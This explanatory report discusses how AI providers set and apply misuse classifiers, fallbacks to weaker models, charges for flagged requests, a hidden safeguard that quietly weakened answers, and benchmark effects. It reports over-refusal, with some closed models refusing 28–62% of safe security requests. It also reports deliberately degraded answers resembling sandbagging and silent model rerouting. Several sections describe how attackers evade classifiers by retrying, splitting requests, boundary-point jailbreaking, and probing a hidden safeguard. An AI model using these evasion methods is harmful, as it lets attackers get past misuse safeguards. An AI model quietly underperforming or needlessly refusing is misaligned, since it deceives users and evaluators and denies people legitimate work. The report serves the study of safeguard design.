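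The same results show why *H* depends on which other models an attacker can use. Even without a proof of concept, both models built more than half of the exploits at that grade, and anyone can download them because they are open-weight. Across the benchmark, Saebo and colleagues found that three open-weight models completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the team could check. A flag on those tasks averts little harm if the attacker can switch to another model. Anthropic's case is stronger for vulnerabilities that only the most capable models can find, but even there *H* should fall as freely available models catch up.

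Rare catastrophes make the average harm even less reliable. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage, while the benefits of AI help are spread over many defenders. Suppose 99 of the 100 malicious requests would each cause $1,000 of damage and the last would cause $1 billion. The average is about $10 million, almost all of it from one request. The 15 extra requests caught by the strict threshold would prevent about $15,000 of damage if they don't include that request and about $1 billion if they do. The most dangerous attackers may also be the best at avoiding detection, so a classifier's average catch rate could overstate its chance of stopping them.

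A large enough *H* could justify flagging nearly anything. Anthropic came close to this reasoning when it defended the launch version of the biology safeguards, which blocked almost all biology questions, by pointing to a possible catastrophe. That possibility is a good reason for caution, but to decide where the boundary should go, the provider also needs to estimate how many dangerous requests a broad boundary catches that a narrower one would miss. Anthropic gave no such estimate when it narrowed the biology classifier in August.

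The calculation also treats each request as a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If a classifier misses 5% of malicious requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting through within 14 attempts. If it misses 20%, four attempts are enough. The stricter threshold therefore mainly delays the attacker, which is useful if the provider notices the repeated flags and acts on them. Anthropic similarly says it aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

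Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it. This makes the safeguard weaker than the calculation suggests. But a long attack may need many successful requests, and a classifier that misses 20% of them would rarely miss ten in a row if each check were independent. Attackers can respond by splitting the work into pieces that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues therefore consider it necessary, but not sufficient, to judge requests one at a time.

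Attackers also learn from being told that a request was flagged. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives while the company improved its classifiers.

### How researchers choose thresholds

Because *c*, *H* and the rate of misuse are so uncertain, researchers often set a limit on one kind of error and then reduce the other as far as they can. Cunningham and colleagues limited false alarms by setting the thresholds of several classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then compared how many attacks got through. This allows a fair comparison between classifiers, but it doesn't show that 0.1% is the right limit for a particular danger.

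*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) limits missed attacks instead. It uses a general-purpose language model as the classifier and searches for instructions that let through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the missed-attack rate below a chosen cap. This suits a provider that can specify a tolerable miss rate and will accept the resulting false alarms.

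Statistical methods can attach a guarantee to such a cap. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares a guarantee that holds on average with one that holds with high probability for the particular threshold chosen. The high-probability guarantee leads to a more cautious threshold and usually needs more test data, but it better suits cases where a single failure would do serious harm. These guarantees generally assume that future requests resemble the test data, which is no longer true when an attacker invents a new jailbreak.

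Sometimes no threshold can keep interference with legitimate questions within the chosen limit. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, studied biology assistants with that limit set at 20%. On one set of legitimate questions, the provider's own safeguards already refused 33.1% for Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Sonnet 4.6, but none for Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini. An extra filter can't undo those refusals, so no setting of it could bring either Claude model within the limit.

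Layered safeguards can together refuse more harmless requests than anyone intended, and a provider that sets each layer's threshold separately may not notice. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards on 100 harmless prompts. A model with no added defences refused 8% of them. The false refusal rate was 26% with a separate guard model and 39% with instructions that primed the model to refuse.

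The threshold is only one of the settings a provider can change. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes adjusting it together with how strictly the provider verifies users, and argues that the best combination varies between fields and over time. The choice depends on liability, regulation and business priorities as well as on the technology. Verification can be included in the formula through *p*, because a provider can assign a lower value to the same request if it knows the user is a hospital's security engineer.

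Recent results suggest that many providers choose very cautious settings for cybersecurity. Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed models, counting fallbacks as refusals. Five refused every risky request but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones. These five analysed code for flaws to varying degrees but refused every request for a proof of concept, including 157 that experts graded lower risk. Provider filters and fallbacks, rather than the models' own decisions, accounted for 99.5% of refusals across the closed models.

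Looser thresholds might help those five, but the results for the other two closed models are discouraging. GPT-5.6 Terra refused only 4% of lower-risk proofs of concept and 13% of higher-risk ones. Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk ones (93.0%) than the higher-risk ones (75.8%), and changing the threshold can't fix a system that ranks requests in the wrong order. The ranking is hard for people too. When Saebo and colleagues compared pairs of expert ratings for the same proof of concept, the two ratings agreed on whether it was lower or higher risk 82.4% of the time.

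## What happens to a conversation after a flag

A flag usually affects more than the request that caused it. In Anthropic's products, the weaker model often answers the messages that follow. Some customers get no answer until they change a setting or rewrite the request.

### In the Claude apps

Suppose someone is using Fable to repair a program and asks why it keeps crashing, and the cybersecurity classifier flags the question. The app reruns the question on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. Anthropic uses this procedure on the web, in its mobile and desktop apps, and in Claude Code, its coding tool.

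The model picker then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user chooses Fable again, which they can do at any time. Until then, Opus answers every question, even one about the colour of a button.

Switching back often leads to another flag because the classifiers check the whole conversation, including the crash question. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before retrying, which should work best when the user's own wording caused the flag. If a file or search result caused it, rewording the question may not help. Starting a new conversation would leave the flagged material behind, but the user would also lose the morning's context.

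If automatic switching is off, the conversation pauses until the user either edits the message and tries Fable again or sends the same message to a weaker model. This suits someone who would rather reword a question than get a weaker answer. It is less convenient when Claude is doing a long task unattended, because the work stops until the user comes back.

If Opus's own safeguards also block the request, the user can edit the message and retry. People doing defensive security work can also apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the cybersecurity safeguards on Opus.

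### Which model takes over

When Fable 5 came out, every fallback went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since added fallbacks to its newer Opus models, so the destination now depends on the subject and the model the user started with. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the rules for those newer models.

| Subject of the flag | From Fable | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
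|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier model development | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No such restriction |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Anthropic considers Opus 5 better at biology than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries. It therefore gives Opus 5 biology safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8 and lets it answer many questions that Fable 5 isn't allowed to. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 has its own fallback, which takes over requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or search compiled programs for vulnerabilities. Sending a flagged Fable 5 request of this kind to Opus 5 would often cause a second switch.

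Shortly after launch, Anthropic extended its visible fallbacks to frontier model development. WinBuzzer (2026) quoted Anthropic's 11 June announcement that flagged requests in this area would start going to Opus 4.8 that week, replacing a restriction that users could not see.

Developers can accidentally trigger the block on extracting the model's reasoning. They commonly improve a model's answers by having it write out its thinking first, for example in a scratchpad section or a data field labelled "reasoning". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists both as typical causes of a flag. The wording may be in the developer's standing instructions or a tool description, which users of the product never see. No other model takes over after this flag, so the developer has to change the prompt. Developers can still ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result.

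### Through the programming interface

Companies that build products on Claude send requests through Anthropic's programming interface, or API. If a company hasn't set up a fallback and a classifier flags a request before Fable has written anything, the API returns an empty response with the stop reason "refusal". The response usually also includes the category of the flag, such as "cyber" or "bio".

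A refusal is technically a successful response rather than an error, so a company that monitors its product only for errors could have many users receiving blank answers without noticing. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals separately and compare that count with the number of answers from a fallback model.

Developers can set up the fallback in three ways:

- They can add an instruction to each request, and Anthropic's servers then retry flagged requests on the model it recommends for that category. Developers can instead name up to three models, which the servers try in order.
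- They can configure Anthropic's software library to do the retrying. This works on cloud platforms that don't support the first method.
- They can write the retry themselves.

Fallback cannot be turned on for a whole account, so each request must include the instruction to use it. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can leave this instruction out. The product would then fall back normally on a first attempt but return nothing when the user pressed "try again".

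The fallback also fails if the Opus model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit for that model. The original refusal then comes back. A company that expects many flags therefore needs spare capacity on the Opus model, even though its users chose a different one.

Before Fable, developers had to do more of this by hand. Anthropic suggested that developers who often got refusals on Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 switch to Sonnet 4, an older model with different restrictions. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* also told developers to remove or reword the flagged message before continuing, because the refusals would otherwise continue. The current system switches models automatically but leaves the flagged message in the conversation.

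Researchers who test models need to know about fallbacks too, because they could otherwise credit Fable with an answer from Opus. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, has added Anthropic's fallback to its testing software. The software records which model produced each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

### A flag in the middle of an answer

A flag can also come partway through an answer, when the user may have read part of it. What happens next depends on whether the developer's product displays text as Fable produces it.

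If a flag interrupts an answer, the text already on the screen stays there. The API inserts a marker at the point of the switch, and the Opus model continues from where Fable stopped. Opus receives the visible text but not Fable's reasoning or any unfinished command to other software, so it has to infer the intended direction of the answer from the text alone.

If the product waits for the complete answer, the API leaves out Fable's part, and Opus starts again without it. This makes the answer more likely to be consistent, but the customer still pays for Fable's unread text. If there is no fallback, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer.

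### Later messages and subagents

After a fallback, the API records which model answered. For about an hour, later requests in that conversation usually skip Fable and go to that model if they include the fallback instruction. Anthropic calls this sticky routing and says it saves customers from paying for attempts that a classifier would predictably stop again.

That prediction is reasonable when the flagged text is still in the conversation, but it also prevents Fable from answering harmless follow-up questions that might not have been flagged. One false alarm early in a long conversation could move dozens of later answers to a weaker model.

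These later answers contain no marker of a switch because Fable never started them. To tell which model wrote an answer, the developer has to check the model name or usage record that comes with it. A company that counted only the markers would underestimate how many of its answers came from the weaker model.

Subagents limit how much of a session a flag affects. Coding products often divide a large job among subagents, each a separate run of the model working on one part. Bricken and colleagues explain that when a classifier stops a subagent's request, only that subagent moves to Opus, while the rest of the session continues on Fable. In a review of 20 files, one of which contains exploit code, the user might therefore lose Fable's help with that file only.

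Developers who use subagents must give each one its own fallback instruction, because calls that start inside a tool don't inherit one. If they forget, one part of the job may come back empty while the others finish normally. Anthropic also notes that a single user message can produce several refusals when many subagents work on it, so a limit on retries should apply to each request rather than the whole session.

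### What a flagged request costs

In June 2026, when a classifier stopped a Fable request before any output, customers paid only for the fallback model's work. By September, Anthropic was charging for some of these stopped requests.

| When the flag comes | June 2026 | Since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output: biology, frontier model development, extracting reasoning | Free | Charged at the original model's rates |
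| Before any output: cybersecurity and other areas | Free | Free |
| During the answer | Charged for the input and the text so far | Charged for the input and the text so far |

If another model then answers, the customer also pays for that answer at the second model's rates. Suppose a biology request contains 100,000 input tokens and Fable costs twice as much per token as Opus, as it did at launch. In June, the customer would have paid for 100,000 Opus input tokens. Under the newer rules, the customer also pays for 100,000 Fable input tokens, which triples the input cost. This is 50% more than the input would have cost if Fable had answered, although the answer costs less at Opus rates.

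Anthropic says it introduced the charge to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Someone who sends thousands of variations of a dangerous question to find one that passes now pays for each failed attempt. But the charge on a short prompt is very small, so it probably deters only attackers who send many prompts or long ones.

Anthropic charges for stopped requests in these categories because it finds the fewest false alarms there. This implies that false alarms are more common in cybersecurity, where stopped requests are still free. The timing also makes sense for biology. If Anthropic had charged before it narrowed the biology classifier in August, it would have been charging mainly for harmless requests.

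Anthropic describes the evidence for this choice in two different ways. The help page for its apps refers to low false positive *rates*, while Anthropic tells developers that it measures low *volumes* of false positives. If few biologists use Fable, there could be few false alarms in biology even though each biologist meets them often. A low rate would be a good reason to charge for flags, but a low volume alone would mean only that few people are overcharged.

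Changing models also creates a hidden cost, which Anthropic refunds. The API stores a copy of a long conversation, called a cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again with every message. Each model needs its own cache, so switching models means building a new one. According to Bricken and colleagues, writing to a cache costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, depending on how long the copy lasts, while reading from it costs a tenth of the normal price. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the switch would cost the same as 125,000 or 200,000 ordinary input tokens, compared with 10,000 if the conversation had been on Opus all along.

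The refund removes this difference. It is automatic when Anthropic's servers or its software library handle the retry. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, developers who write their own retry code must claim the refund within five minutes, and the retry must be almost identical to the original request. Requests that customers submit in bulk for later processing don't qualify.

### How OpenAI responds

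OpenAI started with a similar method but has since relied more on extra checks and refusals. The rerouting it announced in February 2026, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, could apply to a whole account. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a banner warning Codex users of "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which suggests that OpenAI was tracking flags across conversations.

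At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line program showed a notice when rerouting happened. In the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), one user reported that the model had become slower and felt different, and that they then found GPT-5.2's name in the logs. This is a single account, but it matches OpenAI's description of how it was introducing the notices.

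With GPT-5.6, OpenAI made the weaker model optional. A flagged request triggered a slower, additional check while the user waited. If the check cleared the answer, the original model continued. Otherwise, the user saw a message that the content could not be shown. Anyone who did not want to wait could retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, less capable model without the additional check. OpenAI offered this choice because GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but also caused more trouble for harmless users.

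Repeated flags could still affect a whole account. After many requests that looked risky, OpenAI might temporarily run the additional check on everything the user sent to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to security or biology. New risky activity extended this period. This was milder than the February rerouting because the user kept the stronger model, though the checks caused delays.

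OpenAI's later, shorter public explanation, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, describes the delay and the possible block but no longer mentions Luna or checks on whole accounts. The smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors, so some of these features may still exist.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at its release in September 2026, also pauses for a second check. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), classifiers monitor the model's activations and stop the text from reaching the user when they detect a possible problem. The second check then either lets the answer continue or blocks it. The system card describes no fallback to a weaker model. Astra's monitor for unauthorised actions can also pause a task until the user reviews it.

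OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter standard to accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, refusing most of the dual-use cybersecurity work it would normally do. These users keep the strongest model for everything else, which they would lose under a fallback that lasts for the rest of a conversation. However, a security professional whom OpenAI has wrongly rated as higher risk gets a refusal instead of a weaker answer.

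OpenAI still reroutes some requests. Users of Daybreak, the newer name of its trusted access programme for cybersecurity, may see a message that a request went to a fallback model, according to OpenAI's current troubleshooting advice.

The harshest response is on OpenAI's API, where OpenAI can temporarily withdraw access to the model if suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a set level. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises companies to give each of their users a separate identifier, so that OpenAI can suspend one person after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, it may suspend the entire organisation. Customers can appeal if they need access before the seven-day suspension ends.

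| Response to a flag | Who answers the request | What happens to later harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback in the Claude apps | An Opus model | Opus answers until the user switches back |
| Fallback in Anthropic's API | An Opus model, if the developer has set it up | Most go straight to Opus for about an hour |
| Rerouting from GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 may answer them too |
| Extra check on GPT-5.6 | The original model after a delay, Luna if the user prefers, or nobody | They may be slower after repeated flags |
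| Stricter refusals by GPT-6 Astra | Nobody | Astra answers |
| Suspension from OpenAI's API | Nobody | The user or organisation has no access to the model |

When an extra check clears a harmless request, the stronger model answers it. Fable's second-stage classifier also clears harmless requests before the system flags them, so the two companies differ more in what happens after the final check flags a request. If that request is harmless, a Fable user usually still gets an answer from an Opus model, while an Astra user gets none.

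## Visible notices and hidden restrictions

The fallbacks described so far can all be detected, for example from a notice to the user or a model name in the developer's records. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, it also had a hidden safeguard. If Anthropic's systems detected a request about frontier AI development, Fable still answered, but Anthropic weakened the answer without telling the user.

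### How the hidden safeguard worked

Anthropic's original system card, quoted at length in the LessWrong post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), gave examples of how the company might weaken an answer:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the provider adds to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
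- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour and leaves the rest alone.

Anthropic did not say which of these it used. It expected Fable to stay helpful and behave normally, but to be less effective at this kind of work. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The system card cited recent models' ability to speed up their own development, as well as the worry about speeding up less careful developers. It did not explain why users should not be told.

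Anthropic hid the safeguard's effect on individual requests but disclosed the policy on page 13 of a 319-page document, where few users would look. In the launch post, Anthropic listed only the restrictions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever those caused a fallback. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison said he believed Anthropic had never announced a silent intervention of this kind before.

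### The objections and the reversal

Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile" in a post that WinBuzzer reproduced, and said it could silently damage all sorts of work, including his own. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade these requests openly, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. The inconsistency made him suspect that Anthropic was protecting its market position.

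Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect said it felt as though Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5*). Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the restriction would hold back people using AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease. His examples go beyond the narrow engineering work that Anthropic said it was targeting, but nobody outside the company could check which work the classifier covered.

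Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch, and apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.

The change addressed the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison (2026) welcomed it in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but said the change did not fully repair the broken trust. The blogger thezvi considered the matter mostly solved. He also defended the restriction, arguing that a company may reasonably stop customers from using its product to build competing models, even if its motive is partly commercial.

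### Why a hidden safeguard can be narrower

Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard only when it stopped hiding it. In the statement Willison quotes, the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

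An attacker can gradually learn where the boundary is by rewording flagged requests until they pass, so the provider needs a wide safety margin. If the attacker can't find the boundary, the provider can draw it much closer to the requests it wants to stop.

Attackers can also automate this search. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method published by the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly adjusts prompts according to whether the classifier flags them. It has found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. Such a method gets much less information from a slightly worse answer than from a notice that the safeguard was triggered.

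The size of the trade-off is less clear because Anthropic warned of more false positives without estimating how many. The description of the safeguard in the revised system card no longer includes the 0.03% figure and says only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research. The quick reversal also weakens the argument about time. Anthropic began introducing the visible version within days, so it could have launched with one if it had accepted the extra false alarms.

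### Whether secrecy stops a determined attacker

According to thezvi, Anthropic said its main targets were foreign adversaries, whom it can't deter with terms of service or account bans. They also have the most time and money to study a hidden safeguard.

A commenter on the LessWrong post described how they might test jailbreaks against a hidden safeguard. They would first send a few hundred blatant requests about frontier development, which the safeguard would almost certainly catch, to learn what a weakened answer looks like. Then they would try jailbreaks and treat any answer no better than that baseline as a refusal. A task with a numerical score, such as making code run faster, would make the comparison easier.

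Another commenter replied that the method takes many attempts if Fable's advantage shows only occasionally. Suppose, with invented figures, that the unrestricted model has an excellent idea in 10% of its answers and the weakened model never does. An attacker testing a jailbreak that works would still see *n* ordinary answers in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 29, so the attacker would need 29 attempts to conclude with reasonable confidence that a jailbreak had failed, compared with one attempt if the system displayed a notice.

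Those extra requests cost money and give Anthropic a pattern to detect. But a legitimate user who wants Fable's best idea might also ask the same question many times, so the pattern would not always stand out. If every answer from the unrestricted model is clearly better, the attacker needs very few attempts.

Secrecy slows attackers down, but less so when they can easily measure the quality of an answer. Much of the work Anthropic restricted is fairly easy to measure, because engineers can time a training system or count how much computation it wastes. A well-funded laboratory could probably have detected the weakening, though it would have needed more attempts for each jailbreak.

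*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* also asks why Anthropic did not hide its other safeguards, if hiding them works better. For example, Fable could have pretended to search for software vulnerabilities and reported only the obvious ones. A possible answer is that this would endanger defenders, because a security team that received a falsely reassuring report might leave a serious flaw unpatched. A team that sees a fallback notice knows to look again.

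### What a hidden restriction does to everyone else

An engineer who asks how to divide a training run among hundreds of machines may not be able to tell a mediocre answer from the best one. If Fable weakens its answer without saying so, the engineer could build the slower design and pay for the wasted computing time. If Fable disclosed the restriction, they could ask a colleague or try another company's model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers were worried about having already spent money on a model that was not doing what they expected.

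Users can't rely on noticing a downgrade themselves. After the reversal, a LessWrong commenter was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that they would not have known about the switch without the notice. The downgrade seems to have affected this user little, but they could judge that only because they knew about it.

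Hidden restrictions also cause problems for researchers who measure AI models. A safeguard that affects 0.03% of all traffic could affect nearly every question in a test of AI development skills, and researchers who couldn't see it would record the restriction as a weakness of the model. If their scores were lower than Anthropic's, the company could blame the safeguard and nobody outside could check. The error would also matter for safety, because outsiders tracking how well models can do AI research would underestimate the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Fable. Visible fallbacks cause measurement problems too, but researchers can count how often they occur.

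When a restriction is hidden, users can't report false alarms they don't know about, so the provider loses evidence it could use to improve the classifier. The restriction could also grow without anyone outside noticing.

The damage to trust depends on how likely users are to be affected, which can be roughly calculated from Anthropic's two estimates. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests. If each sent ten times the average, it would have affected 3%. Suppose also that 5% of Fable's unrestricted answers are poor, and that every restricted answer is poor.

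| User | Share of requests restricted | Chance that a poor answer came from the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Average across all traffic | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| Affected organisation with ten times the average traffic | 3% | 38% |
| Affected organisation with average traffic | 30% | 90% |

Users could not tell whether the safeguard had caused a poor answer. For most users it would not have, but some AI developers would have been right to suspect it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the author's friends in AI safety research could work out whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, and that they became very reluctant to use Fable. Their work often involves training models and studying how those models work internally, which is close to what Anthropic restricted.

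thezvi made a similar point with hypothetical figures. If users worry about 3% of their requests, he argued, that is far worse than openly downgrading 0.3% of them, even though 0.3% is ten times Anthropic's estimate for the hidden version. This is a strong argument for visibility, because a notice limits the doubt to the requests that the safeguard has flagged. It assumes that users believe the provider when there is no notice, and some were already suspicious. Goldman notes that developers had complained earlier in the year about quiet changes to Claude Code that they said made it worse.

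In Anthropic's defence, thezvi pointed out that every AI company limits its models in ways users can't see, such as by training them to avoid sexual or violent content. But those limits generally apply to everyone, so outsiders can find them by testing the model. Fable's safeguard switched on only for particular requests, so a researcher who tested the model on other subjects would have found nothing wrong.

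The secrecy also made the model resemble one that AI safety researchers try to prevent, which appears to help while deliberately doing worse than it could. In its own system card, Anthropic assesses the risk of a model undermining research at other AI developers. In that scenario the model acts against its developer's wishes, whereas here Anthropic chose the behaviour. A user who received a weakened answer could not tell which had happened.

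Anthropic also recorded concerns about the model's own welfare. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5, but the launch version did not increase apparent distress. In interviews, Mythos 5 preferred the later visible version, though it still expressed some concerns.

### The complaints about Codex

OpenAI had faced complaints about missing notices four months earlier, after it began rerouting some GPT-5.3-Codex requests to GPT-5.2. One user discovered the switch in their logs on 12 February 2026, after working with the model since that morning. A later comment in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* reported that the rerouting had returned even though the user had verified their identity, which was supposed to restore access. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user accused the company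 of taking the model away from people through false cybersecurity alarms.

OpenAI said it was taking a precautionary approach to the model's cybersecurity skills and expected the rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but it gave no percentage. It acknowledged that the system might flag legitimate work, asked users to report mistakes, and said notices would appear in all versions of Codex within days. A bug apparently caused some of the February flags, and OpenAI fixed it.

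Both companies gave some customers weaker answers without a clear warning, but OpenAI's logs showed which model had replied, so a suspicious user could check, as this user did. Fable's hidden safeguard left the same model name on every answer. Anthropic had intended its safeguard to stay hidden, whereas OpenAI was already introducing notices and seems to have launched the rerouting before they were ready.

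Few people read logs while they work, so during the delay many Codex users still could not tell which model they were using. By the end of April, the Codex app and command-line program displayed a notice when rerouting occurred, according to Vaughan. He advised companies with compliance requirements to allow for the switches in their audit records, because a session might not run on the model they had configured.

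## How much capability is lost, as measured by benchmarks

Because Fable's fallbacks are now visible, testers can count them and see how they affect scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a set way. In the scores Anthropic has published for the same model with and without its full safeguards, the difference ranges from zero to about five percentage points. The loss can be much larger on tests whose subjects resemble the restricted ones.

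### Three ways to score a model with a fallback

When a classifier flags a benchmark task and an Opus model finishes it, the tester has to decide how to count the result. There are three common choices:

- A **blended score** counts the Opus answer as if Fable had given it. This estimates what a customer gets with the fallback turned on.
- A **strict score** counts every flagged task as a failure. This estimates what a customer gets without a fallback, when a flagged request returns no answer.
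- An **untouched score** leaves the flagged tasks out. This estimates how good Fable is at the tasks it is allowed to finish.

The choice can change the result completely. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives blended and strict scores for SRE Bench, a test named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. An Opus model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The published percentages imply these counts:

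| Scoring method | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| Strict | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
| Untouched | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

The untouched score is the hardest to interpret because the classifiers don't flag tasks at random. Leaving out the flagged tasks makes Fable look better than it is if they are mostly difficult, and worse if they are mostly easy. On SRE Bench, only 16% of the tasks with Opus's help (32 of 195) ended in a pass. The Opus models may be weaker at this work, or the flagged tasks may be harder for any model. It would therefore be unfair to compare Fable's 41.8% on the untouched tasks with another model's score on all 262.

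Long tasks may also be more likely to drop out, because they give the classifiers more material to check. LatchBio, which makes biology benchmarks, found that most flags on several of its tests came after Fable 5.1 had started its analysis. In the median case, the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a data file in a format common in single-cell biology, so the data may have triggered the flag.

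None of the three scores measures the capability lost. Let *r* be the share of tasks that the classifiers flag, *D* the share of those tasks that end in a pass after the fallback, and *M* the share that the primary model would have passed without safeguards. Then:

- capability lost = *r* × (*M* − *D*)
- blended score − strict score = *r* × *D*

The difference between the blended and strict scores measures how much the fallback model contributes. If Opus failed every flagged task, the two scores would be identical, even if Fable could have passed all of those tasks. Finding *M* requires a version of the same model without the safeguards. Independent testers didn't have one in June because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to a few partners.

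### The June 2026 tests

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, evaluated Fable 5 before its release, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Fable came first on the company's Intelligence Index, which combined ten benchmarks, with a blended score of 64.9. About 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, went to the fallback. Anthropic's figure of under 5% is for sessions of ordinary use, so both rates can be correct.

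The rate also varied with the subject. It was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but Artificial Analysis recorded 2% on GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks such as writing reports and building spreadsheets.

A 9% fallback rate lowers the score by less than nine points, because Opus 4.8 gets many of the flagged questions right. In Anthropic's own tests without tools, Mythos 5 scored 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and Opus 4.8 scored 49.8%. If the same 9.2-point gap applied to the flagged questions, the fallback would have lowered Fable's score on the whole test by about 0.8 points. The loss would be larger if Mythos had an unusually big lead on the flagged questions.

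Vals AI also used Opus 4.8 as the fallback in June, after Fable's programming interface refused many requests related to biology and cybersecurity. It said the refusals mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Fable's blended score on GPQA Diamond was 93.18%, the second highest of any model, but its strict score of 55.56% put it in 94th place.

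Those two scores imply that the classifiers flagged between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. The lower limit is the share of all questions that Opus must have answered correctly after a flag. The upper limit is the share left after subtracting the 55.6% that Fable answered correctly by itself. Opus was therefore right on at least about 85% of the flagged questions.

The fall to 55.56% mostly reflects how often the classifiers flagged science questions, and a customer with a fallback would have noticed little loss. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's test, less than a point above Fable's blended score. But Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The test therefore can't measure what a biologist loses on a problem that Opus finds hard.

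Vals AI's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the classifiers probably flagged few tasks that Opus could do. The small drop is weaker evidence that customers lost little, because flagged tasks that Opus failed would not have affected it.

Agents' Last Exam tests longer pieces of work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* describes professional tasks from 55 areas of industry, with results that graders can verify. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, with Opus 4.8 taking over partway through. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives these pass rates:

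| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched by the fallback | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | | |
| Combined | 22.0% | 24.0% | |

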